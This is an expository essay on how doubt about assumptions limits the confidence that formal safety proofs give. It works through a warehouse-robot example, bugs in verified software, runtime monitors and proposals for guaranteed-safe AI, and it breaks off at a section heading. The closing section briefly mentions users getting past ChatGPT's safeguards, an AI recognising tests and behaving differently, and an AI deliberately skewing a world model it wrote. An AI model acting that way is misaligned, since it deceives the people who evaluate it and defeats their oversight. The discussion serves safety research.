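The engineer can prove that her robot stops within 0.8 m from 2 m/s wherever it decelerates at a constant rate of at least 2.5 m/s². She can't prove that a customer's warehouse floor allows this deceleration, though she may have evidence that it does. To combine the proof with the evidence, let A stand for the proof's assumptions. The robot is safe in every environment that satisfies A, so if A holds with probability p, the robot is safe with probability at least p.

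The argument is valid, but it guarantees little. An engineer who is 95% confident about the grip can be at least 95% confident about the next stop. Having a computer check the algebra would hardly raise that figure, because her doubt is about the grip.

### Why p is a minimum

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, found the same structure in estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one, the overall chance is

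P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. A reader might see one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Extra uncertainty can lower some estimates, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher.

For the robot, X is a collision and A is the set of assumptions in the proof. The proof makes P(X|A) zero, so all the risk is in the second term. If the engineer is 95% confident that the deceleration is at least 2.5 m/s², P(¬A) is 5% and the risk of a collision is at most 5%. The risk is lower if some violations do no harm. For example, on a floor too slippery to satisfy A, the robot may be moving slowly, or the person in its way may step aside. If one violation in five causes a collision, the risk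 is 1%. But the engineer needs separate evidence for the one in five, since the theorem covers only floors that satisfy A.

A must also include the correctness of the proof and of its description of the robot. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. A computer-checked proof guards mainly against faults in the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an omission that rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

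### Adding up the doubts

Most proofs rest on several assumptions. The robot's theorem needs enough grip, a working brake, a speed of no more than 2 m/s and a sensor that notices the obstacle in time. If doubt means the probability that a statement is false, the conclusion of a valid argument can't be more doubtful than the sum of the doubts about its premises:

doubt(conclusion) ≤ doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubtₙ

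According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes established this rule in 1966, and the philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic of probability on it. With four assumptions and a 2% doubt about each, the engineer's doubt about the conclusion is at most 8%. The rule holds however the assumptions are related. If they are independent, the doubt that at least one fails is 7.8%, only slightly lower.

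The sum grows quickly in long arguments. A safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of error overall, more than a million times the reported bound. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw had not made the risk look smaller than it was.

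Adams and Levine conclude in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that someone with a doubt of ε about every premise must use few premises, at most about 1/ε, or reason in a way that survives the failure of some of them. Suppose the robot has three distance sensors, and the engineer has a 2% doubt about each. A proof that needs all three passes on a doubt of up to 6%. A proof that needs any two passes on at most 3%, because two sensors have to fail together, and only about 0.12% if the sensors fail independently. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption. It needs its own evidence, because three sensors behind one dusty cover may well fail together.

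### Confidence in assurance cases

Engineers often set out such reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. An assurance case for a safety claim is called a safety case. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step to be deductive where possible, so that any doubt lies in a stated premise. Such a case has the same form as a conditional proof.

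Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on part of a safety case for an AI system. The claim was that people would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. This part had seven components, each of which needed its own confidence estimate. To reach 95% overall, they needed about 99.3% in every component, whether they added the doubts or multiplied the confidences. They expected this to be extremely difficult, and the full case had more components.

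Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both give very low figures for large cases and take little account of why an argument has several parts. Suppose 80% of the robot's stops are on dry floors, where the engineer is 99% confident of safety, and 20% are on damp ones, where she is 90% confident. Each stop is on one floor or the other, so her confidence in the next stop should be the weighted average, 97.2%. Adding the doubts would give only 89%.

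Averaging confidences would be wrong for assumptions that must all hold at the same stop, such as grip and a working brake, because excellent grip doesn't compensate for a broken brake. Bloomfield and Rushby accept multiplication for the cyberattack example too, because people have to detect the attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%, each assuming that the earlier stages succeeded, the product is about 22%. A conditional proof also needs all its assumptions to hold at once, so the pessimistic calculations remain appropriate for it.

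### Guarantees that allow some failures

Many guarantees allow a small failure rate. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out what such a guarantee is worth to someone who isn't sure of it. Let x be an expert's doubt that the failure rate is below y. In the worst case, the rate is y if the claim is true, and the system always fails if the claim is false. The chance that it fails the next time someone needs it is then

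(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

Suppose the system must fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. An expert who argues for a rate of 1 in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim. Even an expert who argues that the system never fails needs 99.9%. If the requirement is 1 in 100,000, the confidence must exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues think that experts are unlikely to express such confidence and that nobody would believe them if they did.

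In the robot's theorem, y is zero, so the bound is x. If the engineer's doubt about the assumptions is 5% and the brake also fails once in 10,000 stops, the bound rises only from 5% to 5.01%. Because the brake adds so little to the bound, better evidence about the grip could reduce it far more than a better brake would.

The worst case is pessimistic, since few systems fail every time. If the expert could be sure that the true failure rate was at most 100 times the claimed one, about 91% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 would meet the 1-in-1,000 requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues allow such refinements but warn that they are harder to defend.

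A modest doubt can matter even if we don't assume the worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their beliefs implied an average rate of about 1 in 100, because they assigned the remaining 10% probability to much higher rates.

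### Doubt that grows with use

The customer cares about more than the next stop. Suppose the chance that the environment violates the assumptions is at most ε at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps. The guarantee then holds for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001 and n is 10,000, this probability is about 37%. A robot that brakes 200 times a day makes 10,000 stops in 50 days. To keep the probability at 95% over the same period, ε can be at most about 1 in 195,000.

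Only doubts about repeated events, such as spilled water, compound in this way. If the engineer has a 5% doubt that the builders used the specified floor coating, her doubt is still 5% after 10,000 stops. She would greatly overestimate the robot's risk if she compounded that doubt, and greatly underestimate it if she counted the chance of a spill only once.

### What testing has to supply

To show that ε is small, the engineer has to observe the environment. If she sees N steps without a violation, the largest ε compatible with that record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − ε)^N = 0.05, which gives

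ε ≈ 3/N

After 10,000 stops without a violation, she can claim only that violations occur in fewer than about 3 stops in 10,000. If the rate were that high, the chance that another 10,000 stops would have no violations would be 5%. That figure is pessimistic because it assumes the highest rate her claim allows. An analyst who began by treating every violation rate as equally likely would put the chance at about 50%, which is still a poor guarantee.

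She would need about 584,000 good stops, or eight years of work by one robot, to show with 95% confidence that the next 10,000 stops have a 95% chance of passing without a violation. This is the rule of 59 tests, with each run of 10,000 stops counted as one test. Even then, she would have a 5% doubt about the violation rate and a 5% chance of a violation in the next 10,000 stops. If she treats her confidence level as a degree of belief, the total is 9.75%, by x + y − xy.

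The record also has to come from the right conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance 2.0* that random tests support a claim about reliability if they follow the "operational profile", the mix of conditions in which people will use the system. Half a million stops in summer are weak evidence about stops in a loading bay in January. The engineer also needs N successes in a row, because even an unreliable system will eventually pass N tests if people ignore the failures in between. Counting successes requires a sound way to recognise a failure, since a faulty speed sensor could hide every violation.

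### What a proof still adds

Without a proof, the engineer could count collisions instead. If she saw none in 10,000 representative stops, she could claim a collision rate below about 3 in 10,000, the same figure she gets by counting violations. The proof doesn't improve this figure, but it lets her learn more from each stop. Most stops have no obstacle 0.8 m away, so the absence of a collision is weak evidence of safety. But she can measure deceleration in every stop, and a thousand readings above 3.5 m/s² are more reassuring than a thousand just above 2.5 m/s². She can also measure tyre grip in a new warehouse before the robot arrives.

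A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those that testers would never think to try. Ord and colleagues mention a bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries that went unnoticed for nine years because it appears only with very large lists, which ordinary tests don't include. Trying to prove the routine correct for lists of every length would have exposed the bug, provided that the proof also modelled the limited size of the computer's integers.

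The engineer can also redesign the robot so that the proof assumes less about the environment. If the company limits the speed to 1.75 m/s, the required deceleration falls from 2.5 to about 1.9 m/s², which the robot can achieve on the wet floor, where it manages 2 m/s². At 1.25 m/s, just under 1 m/s² is enough. Every floor that meets the stricter requirement also meets the looser one, so her confidence in the assumption can only stay the same or rise, though deliveries become slower. Testing alone could show that slower robots have fewer collisions, but the proof lets her calculate how much to reduce the speed for a given floor.

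Because the proof names its assumptions, the engineer also knows what to monitor once the robot is at work.

### Putting a number on the assumptions

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, know of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Researchers who propose a technique usually support it with an example that gives a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and got implausible answers. In one case, they cut the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, and the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

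Their example is a strong objection to that formula, but simple multiplication gives a sensible answer of 0.009%. Estimating p is harder. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Past error rates provide a rough check on the experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Someone who claims only a one-in-a-million doubt about an environment model should be able to explain why the model is so much more reliable than published research.

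An expert may also be unable to give a single number. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) uses a theory that lets people leave part of their belief unassigned. The engineer might put 60% on adequate grip and 10% on inadequate grip, and leave 30% open because she has never seen the building. The conditional argument still works, since it needs only a lower limit for p, here 60%. But if she can't defend any lower limit above zero, the theorem gives her no minimum probability that the robot is safe in that warehouse.

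Avoiding numbers is also risky. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. But they also recall that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Rough numbers are safest in comparisons. If the engineer's doubt is about 5% for the grip and 0.01% for the brake, she should investigate the grip first, even if the 5% should have been 2% or 10%.

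### A second argument

When doubt about one argument is too large, engineers can look for another that reaches the same conclusion from different premises. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare the informal case for this with the case for multi-version software, where teams write several versions of a program, hoping they won't all fail together. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider similarly combined several arguments about black holes. Physicists argued that any black holes would decay, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that any able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination significantly stronger than any one of these arguments, but still wanted further analysis.

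If two arguments for a claim fail independently, the doubts about them can be multiplied to give the combined doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing supports the claim with 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, supports it with 90%. The combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. If an assessor is only 90% sure that the arguments are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%.

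That is too pessimistic, because it is below the 95% from testing alone. Even if the two arguments always fail together, the claim keeps at least the confidence of the better one, as Bloomfield and Rushby show elsewhere in the report. A fairer calculation gives 99.5% if the arguments are independent and at least 95% if they are not. Together these give an overall confidence of at least about 99%.

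A proof and a series of tests may both rely on the same faulty specification. If the engineer takes both the theorem and the pass mark for the tests from a specification that gives the wrong stopping distance, the robot can satisfy both and still hit the obstacle. In an example with invented numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby gave an incorrect system a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the means of judging the results came from the same specification as the system. The chance fell to 13% when they required good evidence that the specification was testable.

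The engineer might add an emergency brake and prove that it would also stop the robot in time. But both brakes act through the tyres, so a wet floor could keep both from working as proved. A steel barrier bolted in front of the obstacle doesn't depend on the tyres' grip. If she has 5% doubt about the brake argument and 10% about the barrier argument, and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5%.

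## Verified systems whose environment assumptions failed

Several researchers have searched for faults in software that its developers had proved correct. Most of the faults they found were in the trusted computing base, which is the set of parts that a proof relies on but doesn't cover. It includes the specification, the tools that check the proof and compile the program, and the operating system and hardware underneath. The environment of such a program is mostly other software and a network.

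### Where proved code meets the network

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and comes with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven came from flaws or limits in the "shim layer", the code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate.

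One of Chapar's bugs came from duplicate packets. Suppose client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. Chapar is meant to provide causal consistency, so any client that reads the reply must also be able to read the request. But the network delivers a second copy of the packet carrying "NA" to another server. Before applying an update, that server checks only that it has applied the update's dependencies. An old update always passes this check, so the server overwrites "Request" with "NA". Client C then reads "Reply" from this server but finds "NA" instead of "Request".

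The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but Chapar's servers communicated over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. The developers replied, correctly, that consistency is guaranteed if the network has the properties assumed in the proof, but UDP does not guarantee those properties.

Some assumptions were harder to notice because nobody had written them down. A Verdi server crashed after another fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory. The proof did not limit how much memory the function could use.

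The bugs in the tools and specifications didn't make any server misbehave, but they could have let a faulty program pass verification. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the prover had crashed, so it approved any program, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet's specification also didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the filter for repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, but they added a comment to the code explaining it.

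Fonseca and colleagues explain that the proved protocols did so well because a proved component can fail only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier misses it, whereas in unproved code the mistake alone is enough. They therefore built a set of tests for the specification, the tools and the shim layer, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A proved compression program

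AI agents can now write and prove such software. Ten of them built lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, and proved it in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem would also hold if compression and decompression both left the file unchanged, so it matters that the agents proved other properties too.

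kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in 2026 by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, in case an AI agent would give up on code that it knew had a proof. The agent then ran 105,823,818 tests in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

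The agent did find an overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. A malformed 156-byte file can specify a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 makes the count wrap around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive header parser, which had no theorems. The parser used the size given in the header without checking it and ran out of memory.

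The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for one operation on text. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel, the small program that checks each step, was not at fault. The false proof worked only because it accepted results from compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen the extra axiom that this requires.

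### Proofs that nobody ran

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two encryption libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

One of the four was a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a method of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The specification converts a small number x of d bits into a larger one by calculating

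(3329x + 1664) / 2^d

and rounding down. The constant should be 2^(d−1), half the divisor, so that the result rounds to the nearest whole number. With d = 1 and x = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 832. The program itself used the right constant. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company, explains why nobody had noticed. A correct program doesn't meet a wrong specification, so the proof would have failed, but the build system accepted that proof without checking it. Another unchecked proof relied on the claim that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one.

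On the day that post appeared, Cryspen's chief research scientist published *The strengths and limits of formal verification* in response to earlier findings (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that no bugs had been found in the verified code so far, but that users must still trust the compilers, the verification tools and any unverified code. Bhargavan had introduced one of the earlier bugs, which was in fallback code for a special processor instruction. The modern machines used for testing never ran that code.

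The response doesn't address the four later findings. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the libraries must pass verification again, but Symbolic Software found no automated check that ran the slow proofs. Kobeissi's company sells security audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it has an interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the arithmetic. In two of the four cases, the error was in the specification of ML-KEM and not in the program, so it undermined the claim of proof without giving users wrong results. Cryspen has since fixed two faults in running code that Symbolic Software (2026) reported later that February.

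Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but large differences in how the two projects documented their limits and ran their proofs. A second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines the tool that translates Cryspen's programs into the language of the proofs. The tool can distort the programs' meaning, so it also belongs to the trusted computing base.

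### What bug counts cannot show

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 known bugs, 12 were in protocols, compared with none in the three verified prototypes. This suggests that the proofs helped, but the researchers decline to compare total bug counts because the unverified systems have many more features and users, and their bugs came from user reports rather than from researchers reading the code.

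An older study comes closer to a fair comparison because it tested 11 compilers. Fonseca and colleagues report that it found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a verified compiler. According to kirancodes.me, none of the CompCert bugs were in the parts that optimise programs, which its developers had proved correct.

None of these studies measures a failure rate. Testers choose inputs that are likely to break a program, so the 106 million runs that found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code are not a sample of ordinary use. No one recorded how long the servers ran between harmful duplicate packets. An engineer can't use a list of bugs to calculate the probability that her assumptions hold, but she can have the system check them while it runs.

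### Deriving a monitor from the proof

A robot can't undo a skid, whereas a server can discard a duplicate packet before it does any harm. As Mitsch and Platzer (2018) write in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, "there is no way of reverting time". If a monitor raises the alarm only once a car is too close to another, a crash will often be unavoidable by then. The monitor has to check a stricter condition, such as whether the car still has enough distance to stop at its present speed.

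Their method, which Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, introduced, derives that condition from the safety proof. The proof has the form

A → [α*] S

Here α is a model of one control cycle, including the controller's decision and the physical motion that follows. The star means any number of cycles. The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies A, every run of the model stays in states that satisfy S.

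At run time, the monitor checks whether any run of the model could lead from one measurement, x, to the next, x⁺. ModelPlex uses a proof to reduce this check to an inequality in advance, so the robot only has to fill in its measurements. If the inequality holds, the model could have reached the new state, which therefore "inherits the safety proof", as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains in a study of self-driving cars.

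For the warehouse robot, the model might allow any deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s² while the brake is on. If the robot measures its speed every 0.1 s, the monitor's condition is

v⁺ ≤ v − 0.25

unless the robot has already stopped. On the dry floor, the speed drops from 2 to 1.6 m/s in the first 0.1 s, which satisfies the condition. On the wet floor it drops only to 1.8 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm.

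If the controller makes a decision that the verified model doesn't allow, the monitor can replace it with a safe fallback before it reaches the brakes or motors. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system then stays safe. But if the physical world departs from the model, the monitor can detect only the effects. Their theorem for this case guarantees recovery if the fallback takes over at the start of the violation, but the first measurement that reveals the violation comes later.

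Measurements also have errors. Suppose the robot's speed readings can be off by 0.03 m/s. On the wet floor, true speeds of 2 and 1.8 m/s could appear as 2.03 and 1.77, a drop of 0.26 m/s, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. The engineer could require a drop of 0.31 m/s in the readings, which guarantees a true drop of at least 0.25. But then she would often get an alarm on a floor where the robot brakes at 3 m/s², which is safe. Mitsch and Platzer include sensor errors and disturbances such as wheel slip in the model they prove safe. Some quantities can't be measured, so the monitor must infer them from how other quantities change. The robot has no sensor for grip, for instance, and can detect it only by braking.

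A monitor is itself a program and could have the same kinds of fault as the verified servers. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) therefore extended the proofs to the executable controller and its monitors, and tested them on commercially available robots. The main remaining doubt is whether the physical environment matches the model, and the monitors check that as the robot runs.

### Combining uncertain monitors

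ModelPlex gives a yes-or-no answer, but the evidence often supports only a degree of confidence, particularly if a neural network controls the system and several assumptions are uncertain. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a three-step method. Engineers first prove the system safe under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate it on recorded runs so that an assumption given 80% confidence holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the estimates, for instance by multiplying them, which is correct if the assumptions are independent.

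The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems. The first was a car with a weak engine that has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another within 110 time steps. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and the sensor errors were within the range covered by the proof. The other checked whether the car moved as the model predicted, because in some runs the hill was steeper than in the model. The second system was an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. It counted as safe if it would stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. One monitor tracked its position and heading, and the other could detect a stuck fin, which made the vehicle turn too slowly.

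The table gives two scores for each monitor's predictions of safety. The ranking score is the chance that the monitor is more confident of safety in a randomly chosen safe case than in a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and how often the system was safe.

| Prediction based on | Car: ranking | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: calibration error |
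|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state (car) or current state (vehicle) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the model of motion | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Multiplying worked better than averaging, as one would expect when both assumptions have to hold. A Bayesian method that learned from joint records of the monitors and assumptions reached a ranking score of 0.92 for the vehicle, but it was less well calibrated than the product. Whether the assumptions held was also a good predictor of safety. When they failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time, and the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time.

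The product could still be overconfident. In both systems, its average confidence in the worst band of predictions was about 18 percentage points higher than the actual frequency of safety. Recalibrating the monitors to be more cautious eliminated this overconfidence for the vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The researchers suggest using such a monitor as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety". Calibration may also fail to carry over to real use. The researchers gave the fin a 33% chance of sticking, so a monitor tuned on those runs could misjudge the risk for a vehicle whose fins rarely stick.

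### A model broad enough to be true and simple enough to prove

Both methods need a model that real behaviour usually fits. If engineers prove a system safe only for perfect sensors, its monitor will raise alarms almost constantly, because no real sensor is perfect. Allowing more behaviour in the model makes the alarms more informative, but it also adds parameters and makes the proof harder. Ruchkin and colleagues began with simple models they could verify and extended them step by step as long as the proofs still succeeded. For the underwater vehicle, they added a parameter for delayed heading readings during turns.

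The engineer has a similar choice. She can model the deceleration as exactly 4 m/s², which hardly any real stop would fit, or she can allow any deceleration of at least 1 m/s², in which case she can't prove that the robot stops in time. With a complicated controller, the theorem for the broader model may be true but too hard for the verification program to prove.

### Blind spots and late alarms

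A monitor can only check what its sensors measure. Suppose the robot calculates its speed from wheel rotation. If the wheels lock on the wet floor, the reading falls to zero at once while the robot keeps sliding at nearly 2 m/s. The condition v⁺ ≤ v − 0.25 then holds, and the monitor detects no violation. The engineer could catch this by adding an upper limit on deceleration to the model, since no tyre could stop the robot in 0.1 s. But she would have to think of locked wheels first, just as Verdi's developers would have had to think of stack memory.

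Even a correct alarm may come too late. When the robot brakes from 2 m/s on the wet floor without locking its wheels, the first alarm comes after 0.1 s, when the robot has already travelled 0.19 m. It then needs 0.81 m to stop but has only 0.61 m left. A second brake that acts through the same tyres won't help.

The robot could instead test the floor earlier, by tapping its brake for 0.1 s when it is still 1.5 m from the obstacle. If the alarm sounds then, the robot has 1.31 m left and can stop in time. The tap tests only the floor under the robot, though, so it would miss a puddle just in front of the obstacle.

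## Safety guarantees for AI that rest on a world model

The engineer can tap her robot's brake to test the floor, but nobody can safely run a similar test on an AI system that controls a national power grid. Some researchers want to prove that such systems are safe before anyone relies on them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches and described what a proof would need.

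Advocates of these guarantees want proofs because tests can miss so much. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A good test record can also go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles (or three in a million, for 95% confidence). But other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, and the record would then no longer reflect current driving conditions.

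A guarantee of this kind has three components. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The robot's stopping theorem has the same form, but Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Proving that a chatbot's advice never hurts anyone requires a world model because the harm depends on what people do with the advice, while proving that the chatbot never prints a certain word does not.

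### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The examples in the right-hand column apply their levels to the warehouse robot.

| Level | World model | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | The robot learned to brake on dry floors |
| 1 | A learned simulator that works as a black box | A neural network predicts stopping distances |
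| 2 | Machine learning generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have proposed | The system gives v²/(2a) a reasonable weight |
| 3 | Experts fully audit the causal models | Engineers check every equation for the brakes and the floor |
| 4 | A proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of physics | The model allows every stop that physics allows |
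| 5 | None; the guarantee holds in all possible worlds | The program never requests more than 2 m/s, whatever the sensors report |

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control much of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce models of human users or the world economy. A language model could write such a model as a program that people can read, but making the program predict accurately would be hard. One system can also use a stricter model for its sensors than for the people around it.

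Level 4 would take an immense amount of computation, and even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do without predicting what they will do. The verifier must show that the system is safe for everything on the list. Suppose the engineer assumes only that nobody in the warehouse walks faster than 2 m/s. On the dry floor, her robot takes half a second to stop from 2 m/s and travels 0.5 m. A person walking towards it covers up to 1 m in that time, so if the robot starts braking when anyone is 1.5 m away, it will have stopped by the time they meet. Because the engineer doesn't predict where people will walk, the robot will often brake for people who were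 about to turn aside.

This works because she can state a limit on walking speed. It doesn't work for a chatbot's advice, because if the list includes everything a reader might do with an answer, almost any answer could lead to harm and the verifier would reject it.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Critics object that nobody can model the world accurately enough for the dangers that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes this case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks a world model only moves the problem, since developers must still convince others that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

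The talk criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to verify that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds considers this wildly beyond current science because biologists don't know what all human DNA does. It would be easier to prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, since that requires no model of the human body. However, this wouldn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

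Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a more uncertain model yields a weaker guarantee. Their example is the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound for a model that may be wrong at each step. This is better than leaving uncertainty out of the model, but somebody still has to supply ε. Suppose the engineer's model puts the chance of a wet floor at 2% for each stop, and the verifier proves that the risk of a collision is at most 2%. If the floor of a loading bay is wet for 10% of stops, the proof is still valid, but the real risk could be five times as high. The engineer also can't assign a probability to a hazard she has never thought of. She can widen the model to allow for unforeseen hazards, but only as far as the proof still succeeds.

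Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably. Such an AI would need to predict the world well, so they infer that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is a fair answer to the claim that chaos rules out useful prediction in principle, but a much weaker argument that people could obtain and validate such a model.

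An AI's ability to predict may be spread across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. People could still check the AI's predictions against events, as they do with learned weather models, but building a long record of predicted catastrophes would require many catastrophes to happen. If the AI also wrote the model that people use to judge it, they would have to consider whether its mistakes were deliberate. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

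Causing harm may also take less knowledge than preventing it. To cause a collision, an AI needs to find only one route whose outcome it can predict, whereas the engineer has to rule out collisions on every route. The AI can also watch what happens and correct its plan, so it may succeed without an accurate long-range forecast. A proof made in advance can't rely on such corrections unless its model includes them.

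The remaining reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it also applies to Hatfield-Dodds's alternative, because a list of what could go wrong is an informal model of the world. But methods differ in how much they assume. Relying on a steel barrier in front of the obstacle requires far less knowledge of the floor than relying on a theorem about brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and say that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. That may be right for a specification such as "never harm anyone". In that case, the sensible response is to limit what the system can do until a simpler specification is enough.

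### ARIA's change of plan

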